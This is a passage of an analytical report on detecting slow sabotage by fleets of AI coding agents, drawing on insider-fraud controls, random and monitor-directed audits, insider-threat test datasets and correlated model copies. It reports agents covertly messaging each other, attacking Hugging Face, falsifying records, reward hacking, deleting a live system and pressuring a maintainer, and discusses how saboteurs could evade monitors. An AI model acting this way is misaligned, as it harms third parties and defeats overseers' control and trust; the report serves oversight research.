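Organisations can also make it harder for someone to do harm alone by requiring two-person approval. One person prepares an action, such as a large payment, and another has to approve it before it takes effect. This works if the approver examines the action properly, can recognise a bad one, and isn't an accomplice.

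Suppose ten of the coding firm's 2,000 agents are saboteurs, and the firm picks another agent at random to approve each task. If the agents' aims are independent, the chance that a saboteur's task goes to a second saboteur is about 1 in 200. But if honest approvers recognise only half of the sabotage, the rest still gets through, so the approver's skill matters far more than collusion. If all the copies share the saboteur's aim, the approvals offer no protection. Human approvers would avoid this problem, but approving 100,000 tasks a day at 20 minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours of work daily.

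Separation of duties splits an activity into steps and gives them to different people. One employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the supplier. Someone who controls all three steps can invent a supplier and pay its invoices. Billing schemes, which include this fraud, appeared in 21 percent of ACFE's cases and lasted a median of 14 months. The coding firm could bar the agent that writes a permission check from editing the tests or the security log.

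Dividing duties works only if nobody can do serious harm within one step and the people responsible for different steps don't cooperate. The second condition fails if several agents, each keeping to its own duties, make small changes that together let an intruder in.

Job rotation moves people to different posts, and mandatory leave makes them stay away while somebody else does their work. Both rely on the replacement being honest and observant, and on the fraud needing regular attention. For example, a clerk might steal customer A's payment and cover the gap with customer B's. The clerk would then have to cover B's with customer C's, and so on indefinitely. If the clerk took two weeks' leave, a gap would go uncovered and a customer would complain to the replacement. The Siemens contractor's scheme was discovered in a similar way, when a program failed while he was out of town.

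Fraudsters seem to recognise that taking leave could expose them. Refusing to take vacations was among the warning signs linked to the longest frauds, all with median durations of at least 18 months. ACFE put the median loss in those cases at $250,000. But leave does little against damage that needs no upkeep. If the coding firm handed an agent's project to a different model for a week, it might expose an agent that keeps hiding its own faults. It would be much less likely to find a backdoor that the agent planted months ago and never touched again.

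Collusion is common enough to threaten all these controls. Two or more people took part in 49 percent of the frauds in the survey. The median loss was $55,000 with one fraudster, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. The median fraud lasted 12 months regardless of group size, even though a larger group has more people who might talk. The 49 percent figure is not a failure rate for two-person approval, because many of the victims may not have required it and only 48 percent of the accomplices were fellow employees.

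### How good the evidence for these controls is

ACFE compares organisations that had each of 18 controls with those that didn't. The table shows some of the results.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
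| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |

Organisations in the survey that used surprise audits or job rotation had fraud losses about half as large as those that didn't. The same was true of organisations with a code of conduct, though a written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. All 18 controls, including employee support programs, were associated with lower losses. This is probably because well-run organisations have many of these controls at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The survey also included only organisations that had suffered a fraud, so it doesn't measure how many frauds the controls prevented.

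The 18 controls don't include separation of duties or two-person approval. Comparing small and large organisations gives some indirect evidence for dividing duties, since a small business has fewer people to divide them among. Billing schemes appeared in 28 percent of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 18 percent at larger ones. Tampering with checks and payments appeared in 18 and 8 percent. Corruption, which usually needs a partner, was about equally common in both groups. Dividing duties would produce this pattern if it hinders people who act alone, but small businesses also lack most other controls.

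In 19 percent of cases, investigators said the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control. The coding firm can reduce this risk by making its systems reject any unapproved change and by preventing agents from altering that rule.

### Random audits

A random audit is a thorough check of work chosen by chance. The firm should choose the tasks after the agents finish them, so an agent can't know which ones to do honestly. Let q be the share of tasks that the firm audits and d the chance that an audit recognises sabotage when it is there. A sabotaged task has a chance of qd of being caught and 1 − qd of escaping. If the audits are independent, all of k sabotaged tasks escape with probability (1 − qd)^k, so:

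chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − qd)^k

Suppose the agents sabotage ten of the firm's 100,000 daily tasks. The firm audits 100 tasks a day, and its audits recognise half of the sabotage they examine. Then q is 0.001, d is 0.5 and qd is 0.0005.

| Time | Sabotaged tasks | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 300 | 14% |
| 200 days | 2,000 | 63% |
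| 1 year | 3,650 | 84% |

The audit makes its first catch after an average of 2,000 sabotaged tasks (1/qd), or 200 days. The fleet-wide CUSUM chart is faster, at about four months, but it shows only that the flag rate has risen, while the audit identifies a damaged task.

Going slower doesn't help a saboteur against random audits. If the agents sabotage one task a day instead of ten, the first catch takes 2,000 days on average, but they still spoil 2,000 tasks before it. Spreading the sabotage among more agents doesn't help either, because the formula depends only on the number of sabotaged tasks. With a CUSUM chart, by contrast, slower sabotage can do more total damage before the alarm.

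To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 300 tasks sabotaged in a month, the firm needs qd to be about 0.01. If d is 0.5, it needs to audit 2,000 tasks a day, or 2 percent of the total.

Longer audits can delay detection because the firm can do fewer of them. If it replaced its 100 audits of 20 minutes with 33 of an hour each, and auditors recognised 90 percent of the sabotage instead of half, the first catch would take about 333 days instead of 200.

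Auditing only the 5,000 daily tasks that touch permissions, logs or passwords would cut the wait to about ten days, if all the sabotage is among them.

A clean audit record is weak evidence of safety. If agents sabotaged ten tasks a day, 3,000 random audits over a month would have an 86 percent chance of missing all of them. If all 3,000 audits were clean, they would rule out only rates above about 200 sabotaged tasks a day, with 95 percent confidence.

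### Auditing what the monitor flags

The firm can use its monitor to choose which tasks to audit. The original monitor flags about 1,008 tasks a day, of which 8 are sabotaged. If reviewers audit 100 of these at random, they examine an average of 0.79 sabotaged tasks a day and recognise half of them:

100 × (8 / 1,008) × 0.5 = 0.40 catches a day

The first catch therefore takes about 2.5 days instead of 200, and the agents spoil about 25 tasks instead of 2,000. This 79-fold speedup equals the monitor's lift, so a monitor can be very useful for directing audits even when nearly all its alarms are false.

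This depends on the monitor keeping its 80 percent detection rate against the sabotage that occurs. A saboteur who learns what the monitor flags can avoid those actions. The table shows how the average time to the first catch changes as the monitor's detection rate falls while its false-positive rate stays at 1 percent.

| Monitor's detection rate | 100 random audits | 100 audits of flagged tasks | 50 of each |
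|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 days | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| 8% | 200 days | 25 days | 44 days |
| 1% | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days |
| 0% | 200 days | never | 400 days |

If the monitor flags sabotage no more often than honest work, auditing flagged tasks is no better than auditing at random. If it never flags the sabotage, auditing only flagged tasks will never find any. Splitting the audits equally between flagged and random tasks delays detection by 2.5 days when the monitor works, but can still find sabotage when the monitor fails. If the firm instead audited 20 random tasks and 80 flagged ones, it would take about three days to find the sabotage if the monitor works, but 1,000 if it fails completely.

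Both kinds of audit also need a reviewer who can recognise sabotage. If d is 0.1 instead of 0.5, all the times in the table increase fivefold. If the flaw is too subtle for any reviewer to see, no number of audits will find it.

The 2.5 days is the time until a reviewer finds a sabotaged task, and proving that the flaw was deliberate could take much longer. If 1 in 1,000 innocent tasks contains the same flaw by accident, and the monitor flags those tasks as often as sabotaged ones, audits of flagged tasks would find about four such flaws a day, and most would be honest mistakes.

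## Testing whether the detection works

The audit times above hold only if the coding firm's monitor catches 80 percent of sabotage. To measure that rate, the firm would need ground truth, meaning the correct answer for every case. Real records don't contain it, because an organisation knows only about the insiders somebody caught. Suppose a company has had 20 malicious insiders and has found only the 10 clumsiest. A new detector that flags 9 of those 10 appears to have a detection rate of 90 percent. If it misses all 10 careful ones, its true rate is 45 percent, but the company couldn't tell that from its records.

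Undiscovered insiders also distort the count of false alarms. In 1999, the Defense Intelligence Agency's records would have shown Ana Montes as a loyal employee, so a test based on those records would have counted a correct flag on her as a false alarm.

Researchers sometimes use expert opinion in place of ground truth. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a study in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* in which ten experts rated the risk in 24 invented cases of worrying behaviour at work. The experts agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that weighted each warning sign separately explained 60 percent of the variation in their ratings, while one that only counted the signs explained 26 percent. So software can reproduce these experts' ratings fairly well, but the study didn't test whether the ratings were right, and the experts'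 experience comes mostly from insiders who got caught.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, researchers run a detector over the records of someone now known to be guilty. The studies of Harold Shipman's patients were replays, and they had the advantage of using deaths from a real murder case. But the date of the alarm depended on the data and the comparison group, and a researcher who already knows the person is guilty can easily favour settings that raise the alarm earlier.

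The coding firm knows of no sabotage by its own agents that it could replay through its monitor. It could instead check whether the monitor flags the xz Utils backdoor, whose code is public. If the monitor uses a language model, though, its training data may include descriptions of that backdoor, and recognising a famous case is much easier than finding a new one.

### Planting cases in real records

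*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (2014) describes the making of the red-team inserts, the planted examples of malicious activity that PRODIGAL's developers used in the ADAMS program. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote each insert as an episode of a fictional crime series and cast real employees as the characters. Running the same episode with a different cast, or in a different period, gave them another test.

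A detector may flag invented activity because it differs from the real activity in ways unrelated to the crime. In an extreme example from their own work, Greitzer and Ferryman added writing by six notorious figures, including the spy Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler, to the email of 167 people. Software that inferred personality from word choice gave those six the highest scores for neuroticism. This is weak evidence that the software could find a spy in an office, because Arnold's eighteenth-century letters differ greatly from modern office email. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge the mismatch and offer the example only to illustrate the method.

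Inserting harmless activity into the data helps to expose this problem. According to Reardon and colleagues, the ADAMS red team planted three harmless cases, including assistants arranging a golf outing for executives and an administrator collecting money for a farewell lunch. If a detector ranks these as highly as the thefts, it is probably reacting to the insertion itself or to anything unusual.

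The ADAMS scoring counted only inserted acts as hits, so if a detector had caught a real employee stealing files, that would have been scored as a false alarm. The red team and the detector builders worked separately, but both cite the same 2012 book on insider crime as a source for their scenarios. The tests could therefore overstate how well the detectors would find a saboteur who behaves unlike anyone in that book.

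For slow sabotage, the most serious limitation is the one-month cap on ADAMS inserts. The cap was based on known cases, two thirds of which develop in less than a month, but known cases are a biased sample. If organisations caught half of all fast insiders and a tenth of slow ones, 67 fast and 33 slow known cases would imply 134 fast insiders and 330 slow ones, so 71 percent of all insiders would be slow. Even in ACFE's survey, which covers only discovered frauds, just a third ended within six months.

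The cap let the researchers treat each month as a separate experiment. But the company's records covered 24 months, so some longer inserts would have fitted.

### The CERT dataset

The ADAMS program also paid for fully synthetic records, in which both the innocent and the malicious activity are invented. These became the CERT dataset, the most widely used test in insider-threat research. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Glasser and Lindauer generated 500 days of workstation logs for a simulated organisation. The simulated employees have friends, managers, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction that changes over time. An employee whose friends lose their jobs becomes less satisfied and starts arriving late. In one malicious scenario, somebody whose team has shrunk uploads company documents to Dropbox.

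Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data to copy, so their settings were "largely ad hoc". A detector could learn from their synthetic records that lateness is a warning sign of theft, but only because the designers made it one. In their example, synthetic data can show that a detector finds the 0.1 percent of users who use removable drives most often, but not that those users are more likely to be malicious. The records were also much cleaner than the real ones that the program used later, and they contained few distinct threats because the designers had to write each one by hand.

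Malicious users are also far too common in the dataset. In Release 4.2, 70 of the 1,000 users are malicious, or 7 percent. In the ADAMS tests on real records, the red team typically made about 12 of 5,500 users malicious, or 0.2 percent.

The difference has a large effect on precision. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 252 users from release 4.2. Counting users instead of user-days, the detector had a precision of 0.576 and a recall of 0.814. The recall figures in the paper fit a total of 70 malicious users, so the sample probably included all of them, along with 182 innocent users. If so, the detector flagged 99 users, of whom 57 were malicious and 42 were innocent, which is a false-positive rate of 23 percent.

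The table applies the same two error rates to other populations.

| Population | Share who are malicious | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The 252 users tested | 28% | 58% |
| All of release 4.2 | 7% | 21% |
| A company like the one in the ADAMS tests | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In a company with 5,500 employees, 11 of them malicious, this detector would catch 9 of the 11 and wrongly flag about 1,270 other people. Every record in CERT is synthetic, though Kausar and colleagues mistakenly call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset".

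The detector did better in the paper's own simulation, where its precision was 97 percent and its recall 84 percent. But 8 of the 42 simulated people were malicious, and the simulator gave the detector signals about what each person intended, which no real log contains. A more useful finding is that requiring at least two kinds of evidence to confirm an alert, along with some related checks, cut confirmed false alarms from 49 to 0.2 per run. These requirements also raised the average time to detection from 16 to 53 simulation steps, and a slow saboteur would benefit from the delay.

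Beadles and Cain warn against treating CERT as a stand-in for a real workplace, but their test has two weaknesses. Their detector combines two scores, and they chose the weights that worked best on the test data, so the high areas under the precision-recall curve they report are probably optimistic. They also left out the week before and the week after each attack, to keep traces of it out of the normal data. An insider's gradual preparations would appear in the week before, so the test doesn't measure whether the detector would notice them.

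Scores on CERT are also hard to compare because researchers use different releases, units and measures. *OrgForge-IT* cites a comparison in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset. A detector that does well on CERT may therefore do noticeably worse on data from another simulator, even before it is tested on a real company's records.

### Testing language models as log readers

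The 2025 test in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* is now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each read 385 invented log messages, four of them malicious, and found all four in each of three runs. Claude wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the innocent messages and GPT-4o about 45 percent. The researchers chose 385 with a standard formula for sampling a large population, but the measured detection rate depends only on the four malicious messages, and three runs on the same four don't amount to twelve independent tests. Each message stood alone, so the experiment could not test whether the models detect slow misuse.

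*OrgForge-IT* (2026) is a better test because its events form a connected story over 51 simulated days. All ten language models in its main ranking found both malicious employees, but they differed in how many false alarms they raised. On records from before the misconduct began, most models wrongly flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39.

The benchmark includes one slow scheme, in which an employee copies files, compresses them and moves the archive to a cloud folder on separate days. The models first screened the records in seven-day windows and needed two suspicious signals to flag someone, so they could miss a scheme that crossed from one window to the next. All ten models still connected the steps, probably because the same employee did many other suspicious things and the models received the full history of anyone they had flagged. The record of the last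 step also gave the date when the scheme began, which a real log would not. Finding a three-day scheme with that much help is poor evidence that a model could find one that lasted six months.

The benchmark's scoring program also made mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the instructions in ordinary prose, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified an employee whose account an attacker had taken over. The program recorded a miss because its list of approved terms did not include the wording the model used. Anyone who runs such a test should read a sample of the answers as well as the scores.

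### Sampling on both sides of a threshold

Banks can check an alert threshold on real customers, without inventing cases. They call this above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Suppose a bank reviews customers who deposit more than $20,000 in cash within ten days. It picks 200 customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000, and 200 who deposited between $20,000 and $25,000. Investigators review all 400 without knowing who was above the threshold.

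If the bank finds 20 suspicious customers above the threshold and 1 below it, the threshold is in a sensible place. If it finds 20 above and 18 below, it is missing many suspicious customers and should lower the threshold. If it finds almost none in either group, it can raise the threshold and save some work.

This shows only whether the investigators would be suspicious, not whether the customers are guilty. It also covers only people near the threshold, so a launderer who deposits $9,000 every ten days would not be in either sample.

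The coding firm could do the same with its budget of 90 alerts a day. Suppose five of the ten sabotaged tasks each day rank between 91st and 1,000th in suspicion. If reviewers check ten random tasks a day from that range and recognise half of the sabotage they see, they will make their first catch after about 36 days on average. If those five tasks are instead scattered among the 99,000 that rank lower, ten random checks a day would take nearly 11 years. Sampling just below the alert threshold can therefore find sabotage the monitor almost caught with few checks a day. To find sabotage that the monitor scores as completely ordinary, the firm needs larger random audits or inserts.

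### How many inserts a test needs

A detector that catches every insert may simply have had an easy or lucky test. If its true miss rate is m, and the inserts are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)^n. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 inserts without a miss, m is 4.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of inserts gives nearly the same answer if there are at least a few dozen. The table also covers cases where the detector misses some inserts.

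| Inserts | No misses | One miss | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

By this standard, many published tests are very small. The models in the 2025 test found all four malicious messages, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent. Every model in *OrgForge-IT* found both insiders, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 percent. Reardon and colleagues describe 54 inserts from 28 scenarios, or about two per scenario, so even detecting every insert from one scenario would have left the miss rate for that scenario almost unknown.

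The firm needs more inserts to measure a moderate detection rate than to confirm a very high one. If its monitor actually catches about 80 percent of sabotaged tasks, the firm needs about 250 inserts to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points.

These calculations assume each insert is an independent test. Sixty copies of the same loosened permission check, with different variable names, are closer to one test than to sixty. The results also apply only to the kinds of sabotage the testers planted, and they can't be used to estimate how often real sabotage happens, however many inserts the testers use.

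### Varying the pace and the spread

The firm could first write 250 different sabotaged code changes and measure how many its monitor flags. It could then combine these changes into campaigns that do the same total damage but vary in speed and number of agents. Every campaign in the table contains 180 sabotaged tasks.

| | Over 6 days | Over 30 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 30 a day | 6 a day | 1 a day |
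| 10 agents | 3 a day each | 3 every 5 days each | 1 every 10 days each |
| 180 agents | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Testing 60 campaigns of each of the nine types would require 540 campaigns. A smaller first round would use 14 of each, or 126 in total. If the system catches all 14 campaigns of one type, its miss rate for that type is probably below 20 percent. The firm can then run the full 60 for the 180-day types, which matter most for this purpose.

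Planting the campaigns in copies of stored records keeps the flaws out of the firm's products and lets the firm replay six months of work in much less time. It also avoids asking an agent to misbehave, which the agent might recognise as a test. The firm should vary the agents and starting dates, and run each campaign separately so that one doesn't help expose another. It also needs to replay the same records without any sabotage to count false alarms.

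The firm should decide before the test what counts as success. An alarm on day 179 of a 180-day campaign is of little use, so the rule might be that a reviewer must confirm a sabotaged task before the agents have sabotaged 60 tasks. Alarms from the test have to compete with real ones for the normal 90 review slots a day, because a detector can look excellent when reviewers have unlimited time.

The slowest and most widely spread campaign sabotages one task a day for 180 days. Earlier calculations suggest that the fleet-wide CUSUM chart would take more than four years on average to raise an alarm at that rate, so it should almost always miss the campaign. But reviewers who audit 100 flagged tasks a day should find at least one of the 180 sabotaged tasks more than 99 percent of the time. That prediction assumes the monitor flags 80 percent of the sabotage and reviewers recognise half of the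 sabotage they see. If the audits do much worse in the test, one of those two rates is wrong.

### Keeping testers and builders apart

Separate teams should build the detector and plant the sabotage, as in ADAMS, and they should take their ideas from different sources. The testers could hire outside programmers to write some of the planted flaws and use an AI model from another company to write others. If both teams rely on the same model, it may write only the kinds of sabotage that it can also detect.

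The builders should freeze the software, its thresholds and the alert budget before the testers plant any sabotage. Someone outside both teams should keep the record of what was planted and score the results. Reviewers should see the alarms from planted sabotage mixed in with the ordinary alarms, because people look harder when they know they are being tested.

Once the builders learn which inserted campaigns the detector missed, they will improve it on those cases. This is a good use of the results, but the testers can no longer use the same campaigns to measure the detection rate. They therefore need to hold back some campaigns for a final test and write new ones for each later version of the detector.

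## Which of these methods suit AI agents

Security teams and banks built their methods around people. An employee keeps one identity for years, has fairly regular habits, acts separately from most colleagues and fears getting caught. The table shows how well these and similar assumptions hold for AI agents.

| Assumption about people | Does it hold for AI agents? | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
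| Each actor has a lasting identity | Often not, since an agent may exist for one task | Own-past baselines, separate charts |
| Normal behaviour is stable | Only until the next model version | Anomaly scores, CUSUM charts |
| Actors are independent | Not if they are copies of one model | Base rates, two-person approval |
| Offenders are rare | Unknown: possibly none, possibly all | Precision, alarm thresholds |
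| Offenders fear punishment | Not in the human sense | Deterrence by audits |
| Colleagues report wrongdoing | People may, but other agents may join in | Tips |
| Privacy limits what employers record | Much less | Logging, investigation |
| Investigators have time | For slow sabotage, but not for a fast attack | Alert queues |

Random audits and results checks depend on almost none of these assumptions. They look for flaws in finished work, so it doesn't matter which agent did the work, how long that agent existed or what might have deterred it.

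### Mistakes, reward hacking and scheming

Some of the best evidence on how agents misbehave comes from two incidents in July 2026, although neither was slow sabotage. In the first, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

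In the second incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

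An agent can do damage by mistake, to get a better score, or because it is scheming. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a mistake. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services had a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

The OpenAI agents were trying to get a better score. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They came close to scheming, because they knew the attack was outside their task and some falsified records of their own actions. But when the agents' reasoning gave a motive for falsifying those records, it was always to trick the scorer into passing them, not to fool people. Wijk and colleagues did find other deception,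 including an agent that disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one.

Reward hacking is finding a shortcut that fools the scoring system instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing a comparison of models in December 2026. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios several times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

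| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. They also can't serve as base rates for sabotage. The scenarios test for reward hacking, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, and an agent that cheats to pass a test may not want to harm anyone. Nobody has published a measured rate of scheming in real work.

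Reward hacking still makes scheming harder to find. If the firm's 2,000 coding agents took such shortcuts in 1 of every 500 tasks, the firm would have 200 shortcuts a day alongside the 10 sabotaged tasks. These shortcuts are deliberate, unlike honest mistakes, so proving that an agent meant to do something wrong would not prove sabotage. Reviewers would also have to ask what the agent gained. A hidden aim is more plausible when an agent loosens a permission check that no test covers, which does nothing for its score, than when it deletes a failing test so that its work passes.

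The two kinds of misconduct may also be connected. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved worse in other ways. A high reward-hacking rate is therefore a good reason to audit a model more often, but it isn't evidence that the model is scheming.

### Identity and baselines

A bank can add up a customer's deposits only if it knows which ones are the customer's, and it is harder to tell which actions belong to which AI agent. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. If the coding firm starts a fresh agent for every task, it has 100,000 new agents a day, and an own-past baseline or a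 separate CUSUM chart for each one would have no earlier data to use.

Names that agents give themselves are unreliable. The OpenAI agents signed their messages with handles, but any agent could use any handle, and one impersonated another by accident. Some agents then started using cryptographic signatures. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each handle belonged to a single agent, and became confident only after tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

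The firm can avoid this problem by assigning identities itself. For each action, it should record the model version, the instructions, the stored memory, the project, and the person or agent that started the task. Its charts can then track things that outlast individual agents, such as a project or a set of instructions, and can run for years even if each agent exists for a minute.

Human habits are also a poor guide to what is normal for an agent. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an executive at the monitoring vendor Exabeam, notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3am or contact dozens of services within seconds. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in intelligence, security and AI, and rated continuous, machine-paced activity as a weak sign of trouble because it is easy to mimic. The experts had more confidence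 in signs from an agent's output, such as doing far more than its task required. Checking for that might expose an ambitious agent, but could miss a careful saboteur that does its assigned task and makes one small change along the way.

New model versions disrupt baselines more than most changes in an employee's job would. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. If a firm moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, its flag rate might drop for reasons unrelated to sabotage, and the lower rate could hide new sabotage. The coding firm needs about 250 days of clean work to establish its normal flag rate, so if it changes models every three months, it will replace each model before that model's baseline is complete.

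Unlike an employer of people, the firm can give the new version thousands of stored tasks that the old version has already done, and compare how often the monitor flags each version. This would reveal a large difference within days, but a very small one would still take millions of tasks to detect. The comparison would not help if both versions sabotage at the same rate.

### Copies of one model

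A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Every copy has the same weights, so a disposition to sabotage may exist in all of them or none.

If a firm has 2,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur, it should expect about two saboteurs and has an 86 percent chance of having at least one. If it instead runs 2,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this model is disposed to sabotage, the expected number is still two. But the copies share the same disposition, so there is a 99.9 percent chance of having no saboteurs and a 0.1 percent chance of having 2,000.

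The base rate for the employees is a frequency, and studying more employees improves the estimate of it. The base rate for the copies expresses uncertainty about a single model, and adding more copies doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The second firm will most likely see only false alarms for as long as it uses the model. Its reviewers could conclude that the monitor is useless, when there was no sabotage to find.

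Real fleets probably fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between one copy being a saboteur and another being one, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means all or none. The share of saboteurs among n copies is then as unpredictable as it would be among this many independent actors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies (ρ) is 0.1, then 2,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent agents. So a modest correlation removes nearly all the protection an employer gets from having many different people. Nobody has measured ρ for sabotage.

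Shared weights also change what the firm learns from a single confirmed case. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy has the disposition. If they do, it has a 90 percent chance of confirming a case of deliberate sabotage within a year. If they don't, there is still a 1 percent chance that something local, such as a hostile instruction in one project's files, causes such a case. Once the firm confirms one, the odds that every copy has the disposition are:

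(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The probability of a shared disposition rises from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. The firm then reruns the task without the project's files, and the agent sabotages it again. If a shared disposition makes that result 50 times as likely as a local cause does, the probability rises to about 82 percent, whereas catching one dishonest employee would barely change anyone's opinion of the other 1,999.

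An audit of one copy of an AI agent is some evidence about all the copies, whether or not it finds sabotage, so pooling evidence across copies makes more sense than pooling it across employees.

### Different prompts, memories and tasks

Copies of a model can behave differently even though their weights are identical. In AISI's exercise, one model left the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, so seeing one copy behave well doesn't show that the others will.

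In the OpenAI incident, the agents' behavior depended heavily on their situation. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model. At most about 6 percent of the agents that OpenAI launched took part in the message board, and those that first found it usually had impossible tasks. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. The copies seem to have shared a tendency to respond this way, although most were never in that situation.

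Shared weights don't fully explain that 90 percent, because the agents were also persuading one another. The remaining 5 percent or so were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents with different weights also joined the attack.

Memory can make one copy of an agent dangerous while the others stay safe. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a hostile document read during a web search could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later. The firm should then look for every agent that shares the corrupted memory, whichever model it runs on.

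After a confirmed case, the firm can find the cause by rerunning the task and changing one thing at a time.

| What the firm changes | If the sabotage stops, look next at |
|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Other agents with the same memory |
| The instructions | Other agents with the same instructions |
| The task or its files | Other work on the same project |
| The model | Every copy of the original model |

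One clean rerun proves little. If an agent sabotages the task in 21 percent of runs, as in AISI's exercise, ten reruns would all come out clean about 10 percent of the time by chance. The firm needs at least 13 reruns to bring that chance below 5 percent. It should also expect combined causes, such as a disposition in the weights that appears only when a task is impossible.

If the cause lies in the weights, the firm has reason to suspend all 2,000 agents, which would stop 100,000 tasks a day. That gives managers a strong motive to blame a stray prompt instead. The motive is weaker if the firm keeps a second model ready to take over.

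### Punishment, colleagues and privacy

Employees who consider stealing risk losing their jobs or going to prison, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. The OpenAI agents did weigh consequences, but mostly for their own tasks. One agent abandoned an experiment because continuing might have made it fail its test. Others recruited agents that were running out of computing budget, or that thought they had already disqualified themselves, because they had little left to lose.

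Some of the benefit that ACFE found for surprise audits may come from scaring people out of committing fraud. The coding firm should rely on its audits only to find sabotage, not to deter it. It can retrain or replace a model after a confirmed case, although retraining might remove only the kinds of sabotage that reviewers had learned to recognise.

Tips from employees exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey. The agents on the OpenAI message board were well placed to report the attack, but most joined it. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the research would be useful and their general inclination to help other agents. The firm can still ask its agents to report misconduct, since honest reports from even a small share of them would be valuable, but it should not take a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

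That leaves people as the main informants. Bollinger and colleagues rate transcripts that users share publicly among the most valuable sources of evidence. They also found that people check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually lose track of what the agents have done. An agent that works well for a year may therefore face less scrutiny at the end than at the start, which would help a patient saboteur.

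Monitoring agents raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring employees. A firm can record every command an agent runs without intruding on anyone's personal life. But agents also read employees' messages and customers' records, which privacy law may cover wherever the firm stores them. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, in which 46 percent named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents. That figure covers incidents caused by people as well as by agents.

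### Records, replay and time

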